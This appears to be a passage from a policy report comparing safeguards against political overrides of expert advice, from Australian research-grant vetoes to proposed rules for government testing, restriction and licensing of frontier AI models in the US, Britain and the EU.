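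Disclosure did not end the vetoes. On Christmas Eve 2021 the acting education minister, Stuart Robert, refused six of nearly 600 projects that the council had recommended in its main round. The six included research on China and on school students' climate protests. Robert said they did not offer value for taxpayers' money or contribute to the national interest. Researchers protested, but publicity is a weak deterrent when a minister expects other voters to agree, as with the British decisions on drugs. British ministerial directions also became more common in the pandemic, even though they were published.

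Parliament removed most of the minister's power to veto grants in 2024, after an independent review recommended it. Since July of that year, a board has approved most of the council's grants. The minister can still block a grant on grounds of national security, defence or international relations, and still decides on some large programmes, such as national research centres. The security exception is the obvious way around the change, because the minister decides when it applies and much of the supporting evidence would be secret. Ministers can also still put pressure on the council. In early 2025 the education minister, Jason Clare, asked it to investigate an existing fellowship after critics attacked the holder's public statements, and the council suspended the grant. Clare did not use a veto, and the investigation may have been justified.

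It is too early to credit the law with stopping vetoes. The known refusals all came from Coalition ministers, and Labor had been in office for two years when the board took over. If there have been no political refusals since, Labor's attitude would explain that just as well as the law does. The law will not be properly tested until an education minister wants to refuse projects. Even then it will affect few projects directly, because the six refusals in 2021 were only about 1 per cent of the projects recommended. That count would leave out any researchers who avoided certain subjects in their applications.

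### Adding a veto in the United States

The American government has moved the other way. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, which requires each agency head to designate a senior political appointee to review new funding announcements and discretionary grants. These grants include most federal money for university research. Awards must, where applicable, advance the president's policy priorities. Expert reviewers may still score proposals, but under the order their recommendations are advisory, and appointees should not routinely defer to them.

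To use the veto, an Australian minister had to reject a named project that experts had approved, so senators could ask about that project. Under the American order, political review is a normal stage for every discretionary grant, so a departure from the reviewers' ranking no longer stands out. Appointees also see the funding announcement before anyone applies. If they remove a subject then, experts will have no proposals on it to recommend, and the loss will not appear in the override rate.

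The order does not require agencies to publish reviewers' scores or appointees' reasons. Counting awards by subject would not easily isolate its effect, because the same administration cancelled thousands of existing research grants in 2025 and changed how the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, pays for multi-year projects. The institutes do keep scores for the proposals their reviewers discuss. An auditor with access to them could check whether a proposal with a given score was less likely to win an award after August 2025, and whether the drop was larger for subjects the administration had criticised.

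## Which safeguards suit AI testing and licensing

Governments designed most of the safeguards described so far for public spending. Decisions on frontier models differ from grant decisions in the number of cases, the secrecy of the evidence, the time available, the size of the applicants and the harm a mistake can cause. Each of these differences affects how well the safeguards work.

### How AI decisions differ from grants

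Sport Australia scored about 2,000 grant applications in one round, whereas a government might decide on a dozen frontier models in a year, nearly all from a few companies. The Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, followed by American companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Sports clubs wait months for an answer, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, acted against Anthropic about a day after Amazon's warning. Much of the AI evidence is also secret, and a mistake may be irreversible.

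Audits are stronger when there are few decisions to review. A reviewer with twelve AI decisions a year could read every file, which grant auditors cannot do, so officials would know that someone was going to check. The reviewer would need security clearance, as auditors of defence spending do. The main weakness is that an audit comes too late to stop the release it examines.

Written reasons work about as well for AI as for grants. Officials can write them in minutes, and Lutnick's letter of 12 June already gave one. He could have added a paragraph stating what the government's testers had found, or that nobody had consulted them.

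Publication is a weaker safeguard, partly because of secrecy and partly because companies have more reason to publicize some decisions than others. A company will complain in public if the government blocks its model, as Anthropic did, but has no reason to mention that an official allowed its model's release against advice. Journalists will therefore tend to report excessive caution and miss excessive leniency. Publishing the testers' conclusion while keeping their methods secret would correct much of this imbalance.

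Secrecy is less of an obstacle to reports to the legislature, because members of the relevant committees can read classified documents. Australia's quarterly timetable would be too slow, but reports could be made within days.

Court review is much less effective here, because a company like Anthropic needs the goodwill of the officials it would be suing. If an official releases a dangerous model against advice, it is unclear who could sue, and a judgment might come after the harm.

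Announcing a threshold in advance is more valuable for AI, because an official with only hours to decide can't also settle how much danger the country should accept. But a grant scheme's criteria need to last only one round, while AI thresholds need revising as models improve, and each revision is a chance to help a particular company. Slow feedback is a reason to take the decision away from politicians, but the small number of rich companies involved might win over an independent regulator.

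Most AI decisions need not be as rushed as the June order. The 30 days of early access in the voluntary scheme are enough for a test, a recommendation and a reply. Only an emergency, such as a dangerous flaw in a model already in public use, forces a decision within a few hours. The rules could therefore require advice before every planned release, but let an official act before receiving advice in an emergency, provided the testers report soon afterwards.

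### Twelve findings in a year

Suppose the testing centre makes twelve adverse findings in a year, six about companies on good terms with the government and six about other companies. Officials set aside three findings, all about favoured companies. This suggests favouritism, but it could also happen by chance. Of the 220 ways to choose three findings from twelve, 20 take all three from the favoured group. If officials had chosen without regard to politics, the probability of this result would be 20/220, or about 9 per cent. Researchers usually want a figure below 5 per cent before they rule out chance.

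If officials had set aside four findings, all about favoured companies, the probability would fall to 15/495, or about 3 per cent, so the verdict depends on a single case.

The test would also miss real favouritism in most years. Suppose officials set aside, on average, half of the findings against favoured companies and none of the others. The result would pass the 5 per cent mark only if they set aside at least four of the six, which would happen in about a third of years (22 in 64). If they also set aside a quarter of the other findings, the test would detect the difference in only about one year in ten.

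Combining data from more than one year helps. If the same pattern recurred the next year, the combined probability would be about 0.7 per cent, but by then the officials, the thresholds and the companies' standing with the government may all have changed.

The calculation also assumes that the twelve findings are separate and equally serious. With so few developers, three of the findings might concern the same dispute with one company. The findings about favoured companies might have been weaker, which would have given officials good reason to set them aside. A researcher who chooses which companies count as favoured after seeing the decisions can also create a pattern without meaning to. It would be safer to draw up the list beforehand, using political donations or government contracts.

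For these reasons, statistics alone would not prove bias in AI decisions, and auditing individual files matters more than it does for grants. An auditor can check when the testers finished their draft, who contacted them before it changed, and whether the official's reason would have applied equally to a rival's model. In the Australian sports scheme, the minister's staff wrote a note recording their interest in marginal seats, which was better evidence of motive than any regression could provide. With twelve AI files a year, an auditor could look for similar evidence in each one.

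### Conditions on restricting a model

After the Fable 5 order, the Atlantic Council proposed dividing the work between two parts of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models but cannot restrict them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict them but is not mainly a testing body. Under the proposal, the bureau could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding by CAISI. The government would publish the criteria for restricting a model already in use, including how serious a flaw must be, and explain how a company can appeal.

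To issue an emergency order, officials would also need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, which the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers would receive within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

Under these rules, the government would have had to put some expert assessment on file before acting in June, and Congress would have seen it by 14 June. The order lasted 19 days, so the 30-day limit would not have ended it, but the limit would have strengthened Anthropic's position in the negotiations because the company could have waited for the order to lapse.

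The proposal does less to prevent advice from being altered. CAISI and the bureau are both in Lutnick's department, so a secretary who needs a written finding has a motive to press the centre for one, much as the Australian sport minister's office pressed its agency. Altering a finding would be harder if the centre had to send it to the congressional committees and the secretary at the same time.

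The emergency standard may also be too strict. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, officials should not have to wait until harm is broad and ongoing. A standard based on imminent harm, with the same notice and expiry, would fit such risks better. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can be used against them, and suggests that review thresholds should not depend on what companies volunteer.

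The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it would attach mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override to any restriction, whatever legal authority the government used. Covering every authority is important because a government that finds one statute inconvenient can turn to another.

A congressional override is weaker than it sounds because, since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, the president has been able to veto any such resolution. With automatic expiry, by contrast, the order ends if Congress does nothing.

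Both proposals focus on restrictions, which is natural after the Fable 5 affair, but they would do little about an official who allows a release that testers advised against. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model and approves a competitor's in which his family has invested. Disclosing the restriction would not reveal the approval. The duty to record reasons and notify Congress should therefore also apply when an official clears a model after an adverse finding. Australia's reporting rules have the opposite gap, since they cover approvals against advice but not refusals.

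### The bills in Congress

The bill to put CAISI into law cleared the House science committee in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). As Transformer points out, nobody in the government or the AI companies is legally required to listen to the centre, and a statute that only confirms its existing work would not change that.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, goes further. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), frontier developers would have to publish a report on each model's capabilities and risks, with some redactions, by the time they released it. They would also report critical safety incidents to an under secretary, who would license private organisations to verify the largest developers' work. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation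 per day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and help enforce the law.

Involving the states is the bill's most useful protection against political override. A federal official who wanted to ignore an incident report could not stop a state attorney general from seeing it and suing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the same arrangement in an earlier draft would ensure that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". Most state attorneys general are elected, so some might use the power for their own political ends, but they would have to make their case in court.

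The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the bill because it would also displace state AI safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel would make altered findings harder to detect, because a verifier's employee who saw a report being changed might be the only witness.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that such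 powers need a definition of the evidence that triggers them, a named person with authority to act, and a tested shutdown procedure. A vague trigger would resemble the "other factors" in Australia's regional fund, which let ministers justify almost any choice.

A Senate draft from September would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to senators asking for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. Such standards and audits would improve the technical advice officials receive, but would not settle what officials must do with it.

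Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### What the AI companies propose

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. Amodei also wants a speed limit on using AI to improve AI and a way to moderate the pace of the whole industry (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace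 the Frontier, Part 2*). The government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. It would have to follow a defined process, meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton).

Unlike the American and British testers, resident evaluators would not depend on a company's goodwill to see its models. Officials would also have less excuse for bypassing technical advice, because even in a hurry they could call an evaluator who already knew the model. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see things as the staff do, so the government would need to rotate them.

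The power to stop internal training carries a greater risk of secret overrides than the power to delay a public launch, which customers would notice. If the government stops a training run, or lets one continue against advice, perhaps only the company and a few officials will know. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combination of this power and capability thresholds close to a licence to train. This power would need prompt notice to a legislative committee even more than release decisions do. Amodei's "defined process" could include such notice, but the outline leaves legislators to design the process.

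Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to an earlier version of Amodei's plan on the grounds that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the thresholds, but it does not count against a rule that would bind Anthropic as well. Stanton reports that the company has delayed training its next model from November to January, but a voluntary delay is easy to end.

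In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government power to block or deter dangerous releases and warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed" authority. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, companies would hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system of rating and assigning evaluators would stop them from choosing the most lenient. Governments can also seek out the advice they want, so whoever assigns the evaluators should not be able to pick a friendly one for a favoured company. Drawing names at random from a qualified list would solve both problems.

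OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, takes the opposite view of government power. Its evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). An official could then bypass the testers by keeping them too short of staff to meet the deadline.

### Britain and the European Union

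Britain's AI Security Institute has influence but no formal power. Transformer reports that it feeds into regulators' work and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre. The prime minister's four principles for an international agreement include independent checks, but they do not specify what ministers must do when a check finds a problem. Without an Act of Parliament, the government could extend its 2010 principles on scientific advice to the institute's findings, so that ministers had to explain publicly why they rejected them. This would have an effect only if the institute made recommendations or tested models against a published threshold.

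A British licensing law would also need reliable access to American models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unknown whether the secret American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British minister might have to decide on a model that only American officials had tested.

The main gap in the EU's rules is that the Commission may leave an alert from the independent scientific panel unanswered. The EU could copy its own medicines law and require the Commission to give written reasons within a fixed period. The panel could then criticise those reasons, and a court might be able to review them. The panel's alerts will also depend on good information about incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty to report serious incidents should be read broadly, because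 the Act defines such incidents in terms suited to AI systems. A narrow reading would deprive the panel of evidence before any politician had made a decision.

### Capture and delay

The main objection to licensing is that it would help politicians and large companies serve their own interests. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) predicts that an agency with power over model releases would come to serve the companies it regulates (regulatory capture). He also expects it to punish companies that the government dislikes, as he thinks the Food and Drug Administration has sometimes done by adding drug reviews for political reasons. He thinks the danger is greater with AI because models produce speech.

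Licensing rules also take time to adopt. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think American courts would probably accept a licensing scheme that Congress had authorised, but they worry that the procedures agencies must follow are too slow for AI. If a threshold takes two years to adopt, the models it describes may no longer be in use.

Londoño opposes heavy-handed approval but considers the present informal scheme worse, because a licensing agency would have to act on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. The informal scheme began before the June order. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, and Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* observed that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so. The United States therefore faces political control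 of releases with or without licensing, but licensing would put that control on record. A country whose government does not interfere with releases has more to lose from introducing licensing.

Deadlines are the usual answer to delay, but they need a rule for what happens when they pass. If models are then approved automatically, as in OpenAI's plan, an underfunded testing centre lets dangerous ones through. If they are refused automatically, a minister can block a model without giving a reason, much as British ministers kept postponing the Sunnica solar farm. A better rule would require a named official to decide in writing when time runs out, attach the testers' unfinished findings, and send a copy to the legislature.

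### A one-way veto for AI

A one-way veto like Australia's for subsidised medicines would let officials block a model that the institute had cleared but not release one that it had failed. This is attractive for AI because organised applicants usually press for approval, and a mistaken approval may be impossible to reverse. Elected officials would keep control over the value judgement by setting the threshold before any company's result was known. The law would need to apply changes to the threshold only to models submitted later, so that a minister could not rescue a failed model by lowering the standard.

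The drawbacks of binding results depend heavily on the quality of the test. With the test in the earlier worked example, where one model in ten is dangerous, binding results would block 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones out of every 1,000. Compared with releasing every model, this does more good than harm only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 1.1 times (90/80) as much harm as blocking a safe one. If one model in 100 is dangerous, the test blocks 8 dangerous models and 99 safe ones, and releasing a dangerous model would have to do more than 12 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Wrongful blocks can deprive hospitals and security teams of tools for finding flaws in their own software, and they push customers towards foreign models that may be no safer.

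A right to a second test would clear 81 of the 90 safe models that had failed, along with 16 of the 80 dangerous ones, if the second test were equally accurate and made its errors independently. This would be worthwhile only if a dangerous release does less than about five times as much harm as a wrongful block. For the most severe risks, it would be wiser to retest a model only after the developer has changed its safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

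The larger problem is pressure on the testers. As with Australia's medicines committee, a minister who cannot overrule a failing result has more reason to prevent one, by pressing staff to change the draft report or by appointing a more agreeable director. Altered advice would then replace an open override, and it is harder to detect. The testers may also soften a borderline result because so much depends on it, or fail too many models because they would be blamed for an accident.

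In the United States, *Slaughter* would probably let the president dismiss the head of a testing centre that could block the launch of models that failed its tests. This veto would be safer in Britain, where Parliament could protect the director by statute. In either country, the centre would need compulsory access to models, because a company would not volunteer for a test that could stop its launch.

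A one-way veto would not have prevented the June order either, because officials could still block whatever the testers clear. Preventing such orders would also require conditions on restrictions, like those the Atlantic Council proposes.

Making a failed test binding on officials makes most sense for the publication of weights when a model has crossed a published threshold for a severe danger, such as helping novices to make biological weapons. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A mistaken release of a model that a company runs on its own computers can be corrected, at least in part, as when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours. For these models, requiring officials to answer the testers in writing and notify the legislature would let them correct the testers' mistakes and still leave a record.

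### Safeguards compared

The safeguards work better together, because officials can usually evade one in a way that another would expose. For example, requiring a written finding makes officials more tempted to alter it, so the drafts should be audited too. Much of the evidence below comes from other fields, and no one has measured how well any of these safeguards work in decisions on AI models.

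| Safeguard | Departure it addresses | How officials can avoid it | Strength of evidence | Fit with classified findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of every decision | Altered advice, bypass | Give instructions by telephone | Moderate: Brazilian audits reduced fraud but not mismanagement | Good, if auditors have clearance |
| Written reasons | Open override | Use stock wording | Weak: Australian ministers' reasons varied widely in quality | Good, with a secret annex |
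| Published conclusions | Withheld advice, open override | Classify the conclusion | Mixed: British ministers rejected published advice on drugs | Partial, since methods must stay secret |
| Notice to the legislature within 48 hours | Bypass, withheld advice | Define the trigger narrowly | Weak: Australian officials' large pools avoided a similar duty | Good, for cleared committees |
| Expiry after 30 days | Bypass | Renew on thin evidence | Little direct evidence | Good |
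| Written finding before any restriction | Bypass | Press the testers for the finding | Indirect: EU courts enforce similar duties unevenly | Good |
| Threshold set in advance | Advice without a recommendation | Change the threshold or add exceptions | Indirect: presidents override less under the narrower trade law | Partial, since test questions must stay secret |
| Court review | Bypass, false reasons | Settle privately with the company | Mixed: it improves reasons more than results | Poor, if the company cannot see the evidence |
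| Fixed term for the testers' head | Altered advice | Appoint an ally or cut the budget | Suggestive: politicised US agencies showed more favouritism | Good |
| One-way veto | Open override that releases a failed model | Replace or press the testers | Indirect: long use for medicines and patents, without a comparison group | Good, since a pass or fail reveals little |
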